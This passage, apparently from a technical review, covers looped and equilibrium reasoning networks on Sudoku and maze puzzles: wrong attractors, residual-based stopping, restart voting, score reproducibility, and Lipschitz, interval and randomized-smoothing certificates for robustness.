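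Wang and colleagues took the idea for HRM's two-speed hierarchy from the brain. Later in 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, and Ge, Liao and Poggio published separate analyses of HRM. According to *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, both cast doubt on the hierarchy because models without it did as well. Movahedi and colleagues found the same with TRM, which averaged 70.4% on Sudoku with the hierarchy and 70.1% without it, over three runs each. The repetition seems to matter much more than the hierarchy.

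### Why a loop solves puzzles that a stack memorizes

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) turned an ordinary stack into a loop step by step. Their stack of 42 layers with separate weights solves 93.8% of its training puzzles but 2.6% of the test puzzles, so it has mostly memorized. Replacing the 42 layers with a two-layer block that runs 21 times cuts the parameters from 105.6 million to 5 million with the same amount of computation.

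| Sudoku model | Layer applications | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 separate layers | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| Two-layer block, 21 passes | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| 16 times as many passes, trained in segments | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| With a fast and a slow state | 672 | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| With trained halting | 672 | 82.2% | 84.8% |

Sharing weights alone was not enough for high accuracy. A 21-layer block run twice scored 3.3%, and a six-layer block run seven times scored 4.8%. Accuracy jumped only when a short block was repeated many times. Stacks of 4, 16 and 64 layers all stayed below 3%, even after a search over learning rates.

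Longer runs needed a different training schedule. Doubling the number of passes raised the score from 32.6% to 51.3%, but backpropagating through 16 times as many passes ran out of memory. Keeping the gradient only for the last segment of the run made training possible, but the score was only 51.8%. Adding a loss after every segment, but still updating the weights only once per run, lowered it to 47.1%.

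The schedule that worked, which Huang and colleagues call segmented online training, updates the weights after every segment and carries the state over to the next. They argue that the current weights produce the states in a long run, so a single update at the end corrects a path that the updated model will no longer follow. Frequent updates keep training on states that the model actually reaches.

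Trained halting gave the last large gain. Solved puzzles leave the batch early, so more of the training goes to the hard ones. Halting by comparison with the true solution did very badly, at 13.6%, because runs shrank to nearly a single step during training.

These results show that a loop generalizes from 1,000 puzzles far better than a stack does, but not how a stack would do with many more puzzles. They also come mostly from a model that mixes tokens with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead of attention. The MLP has a fixed learned weight for each pair of positions, whereas attention computes its weights from the tokens. Fixed weights suit Sudoku because the same cells always share a row, column or box.

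### Settling on the wrong grid

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's state on individual Sudokus. Averaged over many puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from step to step, which looks like gradual refinement. On a single hard puzzle it usually sits on a plateau for many steps and then either drops to zero almost at once or never does. They sorted the runs into four types:

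- The state reaches the solution within a few steps.
- It lingers near some other state, then jumps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- It converges to a fixed point that gives a wrong grid.

Runs of the last type settle on a wrong answer. In runs that linger before they jump, Ren and Liu found two attractors, one right and one wrong. They plotted a two-dimensional slice of states, in which a clear boundary separated the two basins. Runs that started nearer the right attractor solved the puzzle in one or two steps, while runs that started nearer the wrong one stayed there for many steps or forever.

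In Ren and Liu's example, the wrong attractor looks plausible by the rules of Sudoku. They counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box of the model's output and found that the wrong attractor was a shallow local minimum of this count. On the straight path from the wrong attractor to the right one, the count rises a little and then falls to zero. They warn that this does not prove HRM is minimizing the count. Even a loop that reduced the count on every pass could get stuck at the wrong attractor.

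In small models, researchers can prove that wrong attractors exist as well as observe them. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studies networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus, with only 8 or 16 numbers per token. It provides 51 computer-assisted proofs that a wrong attractor exists and that gradually changing the input removes it, at least locally, when the attractor meets an unstable fixed point and both vanish.

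The one-number network with w = 2 shows how this happens. At x = 0 it has attractors near ±0.957 and a repelling fixed point at 0. As x grows, the repelling point moves down and the negative attractor moves up. They meet and disappear at about −0.707 when x is about 0.533, and beyond that every run ends at the positive attractor. The certificates cover only this local disappearance. Where the Sudoku networks go afterwards has to be measured, and they may not reach the right grid.

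#### Four kinds of landscape

Huang and colleagues ran 512 random starts over 256 test puzzles and plotted where the runs ended. They use "attractor" loosely, to include small sets of states that a run keeps moving between. The plots suggested four cases, which differ in what extra computation can do.

| Attractors for the puzzle | Longer runs | More starts |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | No help | No help |
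| Correct and wrong ones coexist, all with low residuals | Help only inside the correct basin | Help most |
| A correct one has a narrow or weak basin | Help a run settle once inside | Help it get inside |
| One broad, stable attractor is correct | Help reliably | Help a little |

Only in the last case do falling residuals reliably mean falling error. A single model can show all four on different puzzles.

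#### When the label is at fault

In mazes, a settled state can be a valid solution and still count as wrong. Huang and colleagues report that most of the mazes used to train HRM and TRM have several shortest paths, but only one is labeled correct. (*Fixed-Point Reasoners* describes the same mazes as having unique solutions.) The loss therefore penalizes a model for settling on an equally short path. Loops trained on this data gained nothing from more iterations, or got slightly worse.

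Huang and colleagues created Maze-Unique, a dataset in which each maze has exactly one path between start and goal. Looped models trained on it did improve with more iterations. Because larger models solved these mazes almost perfectly, the team used a much smaller one, so the scores can't be compared with those on Maze-Hard.

### When a small residual implies a correct answer

Huang and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Suppose a basin contains a fixed point z∗ that gives the correct grid, and the block is a contraction with factor c inside the basin. Banach's theorem then implies that a state in the basin with residual r lies within r/(1 − c) of z∗.

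The rest of the argument concerns the output. For each cell, the model gives every digit a score and picks the highest. Let m be the correct digit's smallest lead over its closest rival at z∗, taken over all cells. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d changes any lead by at most G × d. The output then stays correct as long as d is below m/G, so a correct answer is certain if

r < (1 − c) × m/G.

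With c = 0.9, m = 2 and G = 4, for example, the residual has to be below 0.05.

The inequality guarantees a correct answer only if z∗ gives the right grid. If z∗ gives a wrong grid with the same lead, the inequality guarantees that wrong grid. A small residual therefore shows, at most, that the current answer matches the one at the nearby fixed point. Showing even that requires values for c and G, and c is no easier to establish here than in the general case.

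Within one model, the residual can still be a good stopping signal. In FPRM, the fixed-point model of Movahedi and colleagues, accuracy stops improving at roughly the depth where the residual levels off, and harder puzzles take longer to reach that point. The residual is a poor guide for comparing models, however. A pre-norm and a post-norm version of FPRM had similar median residuals, but the pre-norm version's accuracy kept improving for almost twice as many layer applications.

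### Restarts and how to choose between them

If a wrong attractor traps a run, another start may avoid it. Ren and Liu first tried perturbing HRM's state directly, but this generally wrecked the computation. They explain that the state has so many dimensions that a push in an arbitrary direction usually destroys its coherence. They then perturbed the input instead, relabelling the digits of each Sudoku in nine ways and taking a majority vote among the runs that the halting module had stopped. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting over ten snapshots of the model from different points in training gave 64.2% alone and 85.4% when combined with relabelling. Adding a change to the training data brought accuracy to 96.9%.

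Huang and colleagues train their Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) to handle perturbations to its state. They modify a TRM-style loop by starting each training run from a random state and adding a little noise in each pass, with mild damping.

| Model and setting | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| TRM-style loop, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| With random starts in training | 86.0% | 68.6% |
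| With random starts and noise (EqR) | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| EqR, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| EqR, 64 iterations, 128 restarts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

On Sudoku, an iteration is 21 passes through the two-layer block, or 42 layer applications. The training changes help a great deal on mazes, but on Sudoku they raise average accuracy only from 84.3% to 86.2%, a gain that held up over five random seeds. Most of the Sudoku improvement comes from extra computation. The 99.8% setting uses about 344,000 layer applications per puzzle.

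The 99.8% may also be slightly too high. With the same number of iterations and restarts, accuracy was 97.9% on a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles. That leaves about 43 puzzles unsolved, compared with the four or so expected if 0.2% of all test puzzles were unsolved. The sample is a little harder than the full set, but not by enough to explain the gap, so the two figures may come from different ways of choosing among restarts.

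Huang and colleagues compare two ways to choose an answer from several runs. Majority voting returns the most common answer. The other rule returns the answer of the most converged run, the one with the smallest average residual over its last three iterations.

These rules can pick different answers. Voting favours the answer with the largest basin, while choosing the smallest residual favours the attractor with the fastest convergence. Suppose 5% of starts lead to the correct grid, 60% lead to one particular wrong grid and the rest never settle. With 128 restarts, at least one run will almost certainly reach the correct grid, but the vote will pick the wrong one. Choosing the run with the smallest residual can still succeed. If each iteration halves the remaining change near the correct attractor but removes only a tenth of it near the wrong one, the correct runs will have far smaller residuals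 after 64 iterations.

If runs converge more strongly to a wrong attractor than to the correct one, the most converged run gives the wrong grid, and more restarts make this more certain. Something similar happens in the plain TRM, where choosing the run with the smallest residual can do worse than voting. After training with random starts and noise, choosing by residual does at least as well as voting for the same number of restarts. Huang and colleagues conclude that convergence is useful "not as a task-agnostic certificate, but as a learned proxy".

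This comparison is better evidence for the proxy than their main plot, where error and residual both fall as the computing budget grows. More iterations could lower both without one predicting the other. Choosing between restarts of equal length rules out that explanation.

Sudoku doesn't need the proxy, however, because a few lines of code can check a grid against the rules and the given digits. With that check, a single successful restart would be enough. The residual would be most valuable on tasks without such a check, and the Sudoku results provide little evidence of how well it would work there.

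Other properties of a settled state may predict correctness. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* reports that in SFPRM, which keeps every token on a sphere, the angles between the settled tokens and their input vectors predict whether a Sudoku answer is right. This signal is as much a product of training as the residual is.

#### The same answer from every start

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2022 that path independence explains which equilibrium models benefit from extra iterations at test time. A path-independent model reaches the same final state from any starting point. As Huang and colleagues summarize the argument, such a model has one well-defined state to approach, so further steps can only refine the result.

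A contraction is automatically path-independent, but path independence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a puzzle has a single attractor and it gives the wrong grid, as in the SFPRM test with strong injection, a path-independent loop fails from every start, so restarts don't help. EqR therefore has a weaker requirement. It allows several attractors, provided that most runs end near ones that give the right answer.

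Huang and colleagues measure path independence by comparing the average accuracy of 128 random starts with that of one. The difference on Sudoku is 3.58 points for TRM and 0.13 for EqR, and on Maze-Unique it is 28.6 points for TRM and 1.33 for EqR. This measures how much accuracy depends on the start, rather than whether the final states agree. A model that failed every puzzle from every start would get a perfect score of zero, even if each start led to a different wrong grid.

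The 0.13-point figure is more likely a difference between overall accuracies than a difference per puzzle. If it were per puzzle, nearly every puzzle would either succeed from all starts or fail from all of them. Restarts could then add very little, but they add almost seven points at 64 iterations.

### Right answers that later passes undo

A run can also reach the right answer and then leave it. Ren and Liu tested HRM on Sudokus with only one row or even one cell missing. It often solved them within a step or two but then changed its answer, and it kept the right solution only about 75% of the time. Occasionally it got a one-cell puzzle wrong at every step. Nothing in HRM forces it to keep the given digits, so it can overwrite those too.

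HRM kept its solutions on the hard test puzzles, which is probably why the problem had escaped notice. Ren and Liu attribute the problem to HRM's one-step gradient, which treats every step as a separate attempt at a very hard puzzle. The model is therefore rarely trained on nearly finished puzzles, where it would have to learn to leave the state alone. When they added a partly solved copy of each training puzzle, the drift disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The correct state had not originally been a fixed point, but this modest change to the data made it behave like one.

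Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found a similar problem, which they call latent overthinking, in TRM with attention on hard puzzles. TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% by 1,872. The relative change in TRM's state dropped to 3% within five updates of solving a puzzle, then climbed back to 10% and stayed there. After 36 further updates, TRM had lost 19.7% of its solutions.

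In this case the residual was informative only briefly. Stopping the loop at the 3% dip would typically have preserved its solution, but running it longer to settle further would have risked losing it.

Their remedy, InfiLoop, changes how each pass updates the state. TRM replaces the old state with the block's output. InfiLoop keeps a weighted average of all outputs so far, which reduces to

h ← h + γ(z − h), with γ = e/(βD + e),

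where h is the state, z is the new output, e is a positive score that the model learns to give each output, D is the running total of earlier scores and β, between 0 and 1, makes old scores fade. If every output gets the same score, γ settles at 1 − β and the update is ordinary damping with a fixed step. A low score after several high ones makes the step smaller, so the model can largely ignore an output. FPRM's step size, by contrast, shrinks only when the residual stops improving, whatever the output contains.

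As with damping, the fixed points stay the same, but whether a run stays near them changes. Every puzzle that InfiLoop solved within 36 updates was still solved 36 updates later, when its state was changing by 0.3% per update. Over the second half of a 72-update run, TRM changed 20.9% of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once, compared with 2.4% for InfiLoop. Li and colleagues report that the learned step stays small while the model is searching, grows for the output that completes the solution, and then freezes the state. This behaviour is learned, and there is no proof that it holds on other inputs.

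The TRM in that comparison was weak. It peaked at 62.2%, well below the 73.6% that Li and colleagues got when they retrained TRM with its published recipe. Movahedi and colleagues found that their TRM kept improving with more computation. Looping for longer therefore doesn't always cause overthinking, which seems to depend on how the loop was trained.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The table gives the results that the developers of each model report. Dashes mark tasks without a comparable score.

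| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Attractor Model | 7M | 54.3% | 46.7% | – | – |
| Attractor Model | 27M | 91.4% | 93.1% | – | – |
| EqR, one run | 5M | 93.0% | – | – | – |
| FPRM | 7M | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| SFPRM | – | 96.6% | 87.9% | – | – |
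| InfiLoop | 7M | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

SFPRM also halts up to 2.7 times sooner than FPRM at equal or higher accuracy. On Mini-ARC, a smaller version of the ARC tasks, it scores 59.1%, compared with 55.3% for EqR, 48.4% for TRM and 44.9% for HRM.

The models that converge more strictly do not consistently rank higher. FPRM and SFPRM stop on a residual test and EqR has a trained halting module, while InfiLoop's gain comes from its learned averaging rule. All four score far higher than the original HRM on Sudoku. On Maze-Hard, the 7-million-parameter models and SFPRM mostly score within three points of each other.

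#### One model, many scores

Published Sudoku-Extreme scores for TRM range from about 62% to 88%, mainly because two different models go by that name. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best version mixes tokens with an MLP and scored 87.4%, while the version with attention scored 74.7%. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) lists them at 87.4% and 72.2%. Papers that compare TRM with a looped transformer usually quote the attention version, and papers on Sudoku alone often quote the MLP version.

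| Work | Token mixing | Sudoku-Extreme | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | MLP | 87.4% | reported result |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | attention | 74.7% | reported result |
| Huang and colleagues | MLP | 84.3% | average of five seeds |
| *Fixed-Point Reasoners* | attention | 66.9% | average of three seeds, best 72.6% |
| Li and colleagues | attention | 73.6% | retrained with the published recipe |
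| Li and colleagues | attention | 62.2% | peak in the overthinking test |

The choice of training snapshot also affects the reported accuracy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a retrained MLP version reached 87.5% at its best point in training but only 76.2% with the final weights (82.6% and 69.8% for the two seeds), because accuracy on unseen puzzles collapsed late in the run. Picking the best snapshot by its test score is a mild form of training on the test set, and Huang and colleagues also report the best snapshot for each model.

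The same caveat about token mixing applies to EqR, whose 99.8% score comes from an MLP model. When Huang and colleagues used attention instead, the TRM-style baseline scored 72.0%. Their training changes raised this to 74.7%, and longer runs with restarts raised it to 95.9%. The overall pattern also holds for a transformer, but with lower scores.

FPRM's 94.2% comes from its best run. With a setting that halts sooner, it averaged 80.6% across three seeds, compared with 66.9% for TRM. With slower halting, it averaged 90.3% across three runs on a subset of the test puzzles. FPRM still leads TRM with attention when its runs are averaged, but it might not lead EqR or the larger Attractor Model.

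The widest gap is between the 91.4% reported for the larger Attractor Model and the 71.4% Movahedi and colleagues got when they tried to reproduce it. A missing training detail or an unlucky run could explain this. In Movahedi and colleagues' own tests of a post-norm loop, two of three identical set-ups reached 82% and 84%, and the third collapsed to 15%. Until someone else reproduces the 91.4%, it is weak evidence that solving for the fixed point more accurately makes a model better at solving puzzles.

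SFPRM has a similar problem. Its developers report 96.6%, but *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reports 73.6% for its best snapshot and 14.7% for the final weights. SFPRM may have been tuned less well for this rival paper, and the comparison may differ from the original set-up in other ways. Still, the fall from 73.6% to 14.7% happened within single training runs, even though the model's design guarantees that a fixed point exists under mild conditions. The theorem's conditions held as much at the end of training as at the peak, but by the end the model could no longer solve most of the puzzles it had solved before.

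## How much the answer moves when the input changes

In many trained networks, some changes too small to see on a screen flip the predicted class of an image, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Researchers expected deep equilibrium models to resist such changes because a fixed point can act as an attractor, but *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that experiments contradicted this. An attractor pulls a disturbed state back, but a change to the input alters the equation z∗ = f(z∗, x) and so moves the attractor itself. Attraction alone doesn't limit how far it moves.

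### Bounding the movement

Suppose the block is a contraction with factor c for every input, and let b be the largest factor by which it stretches a change in the input while the state stays the same. Let z∗ be the fixed point for x and z′ the fixed point for x′. Each equals the block's output at itself, so the triangle inequality gives

‖z∗ − z′‖ ≤ ‖f(z∗, x) − f(z′, x)‖ + ‖f(z′, x) − f(z′, x′)‖ ≤ c‖z∗ − z′‖ + b‖x − x′‖.

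Rearranging gives

‖z∗ − z′‖ ≤ b/(1 − c) × ‖x − x′‖.

The fixed point therefore moves at most 2b times as far as the input when c = 0.5, 10b times as far when c = 0.9, and 100b times as far when c = 0.99.

Differentiating z∗ = f(z∗, x) gives the exact sensitivity to very small changes, (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x, which is the derivative from Labovich's theorem. Its Neumann series is ∂f/∂x + J ∂f/∂x + J² ∂f/∂x + ⋯, and the terms have sizes of at most b, cb, c²b, …, which sum to the same bound, b/(1 − c). In the network with w = 0.5, b is 1 and the bound is 2. The derivative reaches 2 at x = 0 but is only about 0.22 at x = 1.

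Now stop the same loop after K passes, from a start that doesn't depend on the input. If the two states are dₖ apart after k passes, then dₖ₊₁ ≤ c dₖ + b‖x − x′‖. Since d₀ = 0, the final distance is at most

b(1 + c + … + cᴷ⁻¹)‖x − x′‖ = b(1 − cᴷ)/(1 − c) × ‖x − x′‖.

This is never larger than the bound at the fixed point.

| c | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
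| 0.5 | b | 2.0b | 2b | 2b |
| 0.9 | b | 6.5b | 10b | 10b |
| 0.99 | b | 9.6b | 63b | 100b |
| 1.1 | b | 16b | 138,000b | no bound |

The guarantee comes from the contraction, not from reaching the limit. It doesn't depend on sharing weights either, because a stack of different layers has the same bound if each layer has the same c and b and receives the input again. Convergence also keeps the bound from exceeding b/(1 − c), however many passes are run.

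A loop that stops once its residual is small enough returns an approximation of the fixed point. If the runs on x and x′ both stop with residuals of at most r, their states can differ by up to (b‖x − x′‖ + 2r)/(1 − c). With c = 0.99 and r = 0.001, the 2r term alone contributes 0.2.

### What is left without a contraction

Monotone operator networks have an equally simple bound, which holds even when plain iteration cycles. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) showed in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* that the fixed point moves at most ‖U‖/m times as far as the input, where U is the input matrix and m is the monotonicity constant. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the steps of the uniqueness proof give m‖Δ‖² ≤ ΔᵀU Δx, where Δ is the difference between the fixed points. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives the bound.

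With w = −2, m is 3 and the bound is 1/3, which equals the derivative of the fixed point at x = 0. Here it does matter whether the run reaches the fixed point. If a plain loop starts at 0, the derivative of its state at x = 0 is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and −21 after one to six passes. With halfway steps, the derivative goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, converging to 1/3 because the damped update is a contraction.

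When a network has several attractors, the derivative can be small at one input even though the state jumps at another input nearby. In the w = 2 network, one attractor lies at −0.957 when x = 0. Its derivative with respect to x is about 0.1 at x = 0, 1.25 at x = 0.5 and 5 at x = 0.53. Just above x = 0.533 the attractor disappears and the state moves to about 0.99. A local guarantee at x = 0 doesn't cover the growth in the derivative or the jump.

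Looped transformers that reach a fixed point on Sudoku puzzles are in a similar position, since Labovich measured spectral radii of up to 0.97 at their fixed points. A real eigenvalue of 0.97 amplifies an input's effect along its eigenvector about 33 times, while an eigenvalue of −0.97 roughly halves it. Both make the loop converge equally slowly, so the residual can't show how sensitive the answer is to the input.

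### From a bound to a certificate

A bound on how far the scores move becomes a guarantee about the predicted class once one knows the winner's lead. Let L be the Lipschitz constant from the input to the class scores. When the input moves by δ, the vector of scores moves by at most Lδ. The lead shrinks fastest when the winner falls and its rival rises by the same amount, Lδ/√2 each. The prediction is therefore safe for every change smaller than

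lead / (L√2).

With a lead of 2, this radius is 0.14 if L = 10 and 0.014 if L = 100. The certificate covers every possible change within that radius, including those no attacker has tried. Brau and colleagues stress that it certifies stability and not correctness, so a confidently wrong prediction also gets a large radius.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to classify the same way after any change up to a given size, called the radius. Many use a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over one image shifts each number by about two thirds of one of the 256 brightness levels.

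### Lipschitz bounds for equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer set an upper limit γ on the network's Lipschitz constant before training. Their network (LBEN) has the same form as the monotone operator network, z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), followed by a linear output matrix. They compute W from γ, U, the output matrix and other freely trainable matrices so that the network stays within the limit whatever values these matrices take.

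Revay and colleagues also widen the class of allowed networks by giving each unit its own positive weight in the monotonicity condition. Suppose the state has two numbers, where the first depends on the second with strength a, and the second depends only on itself, with strength s. Winston and Kolter's condition requires a² < 4(1 − s). Revay and colleagues' condition requires only s < 1, however large a is, because the first number doesn't affect the second. On small image benchmarks, they found that attacks moved the output nearly as much as the bound allowed.

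*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) proves that several kinds of fixed-depth layer designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 are special cases of LBEN. Converting these layers to LBEN form preserves the constant, so one can train a fixed-depth network, convert it and continue training it as an equilibrium model. In theory, equilibrium networks are therefore at least as general as stacks of these layers, but in practice they have not achieved higher certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

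| Network | Type | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN | equilibrium | 45 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| SLL, 236M parameters | fixed depth | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LipNeXt, 64M parameters | fixed depth | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |

The fixed-depth rows come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and the LBEN row comes from a comparison in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024). The fixed-depth networks are probably much larger, so the gap doesn't show the effect of using a fixed point alone. LipNeXt reached 81.7% at 36/255 with 512 million parameters and extra synthetic training images.

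### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the computation with a lower and an upper bound. In an equilibrium model the bounds depend on each other, so the method solves for both together in a larger fixed-point problem.

Interval bounds can be too wide because they don't track which values occur together. Take the one-number network with w = −0.5 and let x vary by a small δ around 0. A higher state pushes the next one down, so the fixed point moves by only about 0.67δ. The interval method has to allow for the lowest old state occurring with the highest input, so its limits are about ±2δ, three times too wide. With w = −2, the true movement is about δ/3, but the limits extend beyond ±0.957, which makes them nearly useless. Gao and colleagues report that both interval and Lipschitz certificates can shrink to almost zero for deep networks and large datasets.

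More precise methods exist for monotone operator networks, which, like LBEN, have a fixed matrix W and no attention. In *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Müller and colleagues (2021) follow a whole set of possible states through the solver, using a shape that makes it quick to check whether one set lies inside another.

### Certifying by vote

Randomized smoothing doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. If a share p of the copies get that class, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Because p is an estimate, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

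Gao and colleagues were the first to apply randomized smoothing to deep equilibrium models. They used convolutional image models called MDEQs, with 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001. Sampling alone limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ, even if all 10,000 votes agree. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Model | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
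|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDEQ, 1 solver step | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| MDEQ, 5 steps | 50% | 41% | 32% | 21% | 15% |
| MDEQ, 30 steps | 67% | 55% | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| ResNet-110, fixed depth | 65% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 23% |

The equilibrium model does slightly better than a fixed-depth network trained and tested the same way, but its certificate does not depend on the fixed point. Smoothing treats the model as a black box, so the certificates in the first two rows are as valid as those in the third. Stopping early lowers accuracy because the model learned to give its answer near the fixed point.

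On ImageNet with σ = 1, the smoothed equilibrium model had a certified accuracy of 39% at radius 0.5, 33% at 1.0 and 22% at 2.0, and smoothing took 88 seconds per image. The largest LipNeXt model, with 2 billion parameters, reaches 22.4% at radius 1.0, but its certificates hold with certainty and need only a single run.

Gao and colleagues cut this to 27 seconds by starting the solver for each batch of noisy copies from the previous batch's fixed points. Reusing them is safe if the block has only one fixed point and the solver reaches it. Otherwise the starting state can influence the vote. In the extreme case of a solver that does nothing, every later vote repeats the first. They therefore rerun a sample of the copies from scratch, estimate how many votes for the winning class would change, and discard that share before calculating the radius. At most radii, certified accuracy fell by a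 percentage point or less.

The paper's separate comparison with LBEN reports certified accuracy of 62% for the same fast model at radius 36/255 and 56% at 72/255 (about 0.28). The 56% can't come from the same run as the main results, where the model certifies only 54% at the smaller radius of 0.25. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the model's advantage over LBEN.

### Attention remains the obstacle

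None of the certified equilibrium networks above uses attention. The bound b/(1 − c) would apply to a looped transformer if someone proved that its update is a contraction, but dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, and trained looped transformers don't meet the known conditions.

Fixed-depth transformers face a similar problem. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. LipNeXt replaces attention with a step that shifts some of each position's features to its neighbours. This shift preserves distances exactly.

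Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, show what a strict limit costs a language model. They removed layer normalization, scaled down the attention scores, limited every weight matrix throughout training and changed the residual connection to

x ← (N − 1)/N × x + 1/N × block(x),

where N is the number of layers. This is a damped update with η = 1/N. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the whole layer, and stacking layers doesn't raise the bound. A constant of 1 isn't enough to make a loop settle, though, and with the input added at every pass, the bound would grow in proportion to the number of passes.

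| Model, 145M parameters | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training recipe | none | 39.4% |
| Tight limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last bound is useless as a certificate, since a lead of 1 would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶⁴. It is also probably very loose. On a large batch of text, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The trade-off between the bound and accuracy is much better on small tasks. A character-level model of Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Of two simple image networks with equal accuracy, the one with a bound of 15 kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes than the one with a bound of 7,619.

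Another way to certify that small input changes won't change a transformer's answer is to add noise inside it. This requires a limit on how far a change in the input can move the vectors where the noise is added. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) tested noise in two places. Noise added after an attention block didn't change accuracy, however strong it was, because the model had learned during training to absorb it, so it certified nothing. Noise added right after the image patches were embedded, before any attention, worked as the theory predicts. The same placement might suit a looped transformer, since the certificate wouldn't depend on what the loop does afterwards.

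### Attacks, and robustness that isn't there

Most equilibrium models have no certificate, so researchers test them with attacks. The usual attack starts from an input the model gets right and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, while keeping the total change below a limit. Finding that direction requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which for a fixed point is (∂ℓ/∂z∗)(I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

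If this derivative is wrong, the attack fails and the model looks robust when it isn't, a problem called gradient obfuscation. Equilibrium models are prone to it because the implicit formula is wrong when the solver stops before reaching the fixed point. Unrolling several passes comes closer to the derivative of the state the model used.

Without extra defences, equilibrium models have proved vulnerable to attack in much the same way as ordinary deep networks. Gao and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) as part of the evidence. Researchers therefore often train these models on attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training. The models may be more vulnerable than some tests suggest, because several earlier evaluations used approximate gradients, according to *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With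 Equilibrium Propagation?* A robustness score for an equilibrium model therefore means little unless the attack was also run with unrolled gradients. Certificates avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether an attack succeeds.

An attacker could also try to slow the model down. An eigenvalue of J close to 1 makes a fixed point sensitive and also makes the solver slow. In the w = 2 network, reducing the error near the negative attractor by a factor of 1,000 takes about 4 plain passes at x = 0 and about 75 at x = 0.53. A model with a cap on its passes would return an unfinished state, which could be wrong. Published attacks on equilibrium models seem to have concentrated on changing the answer, so how much an attacker could slow down a trained model is an open question.

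A known contraction factor limits this attack too. Each pass multiplies the residual by at most c, so a loop that starts with a residual of 1 and stops at 0.001 needs at most 66 passes when c = 0.9, whatever the input. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato, 2026) redesigns a convolutional equilibrium model so that both the forward and backward solves provably converge. The redesigned model ran up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with a small loss of accuracy.

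## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute, and what convergence adds

A known contraction factor caps the number of passes a loop needs, which also limits what the loop can compute. A stack of K blocks can compute anything that a loop needing at most K passes can, and complexity theorists know a good deal about the limits of stacks of fixed height.

### Threshold circuits

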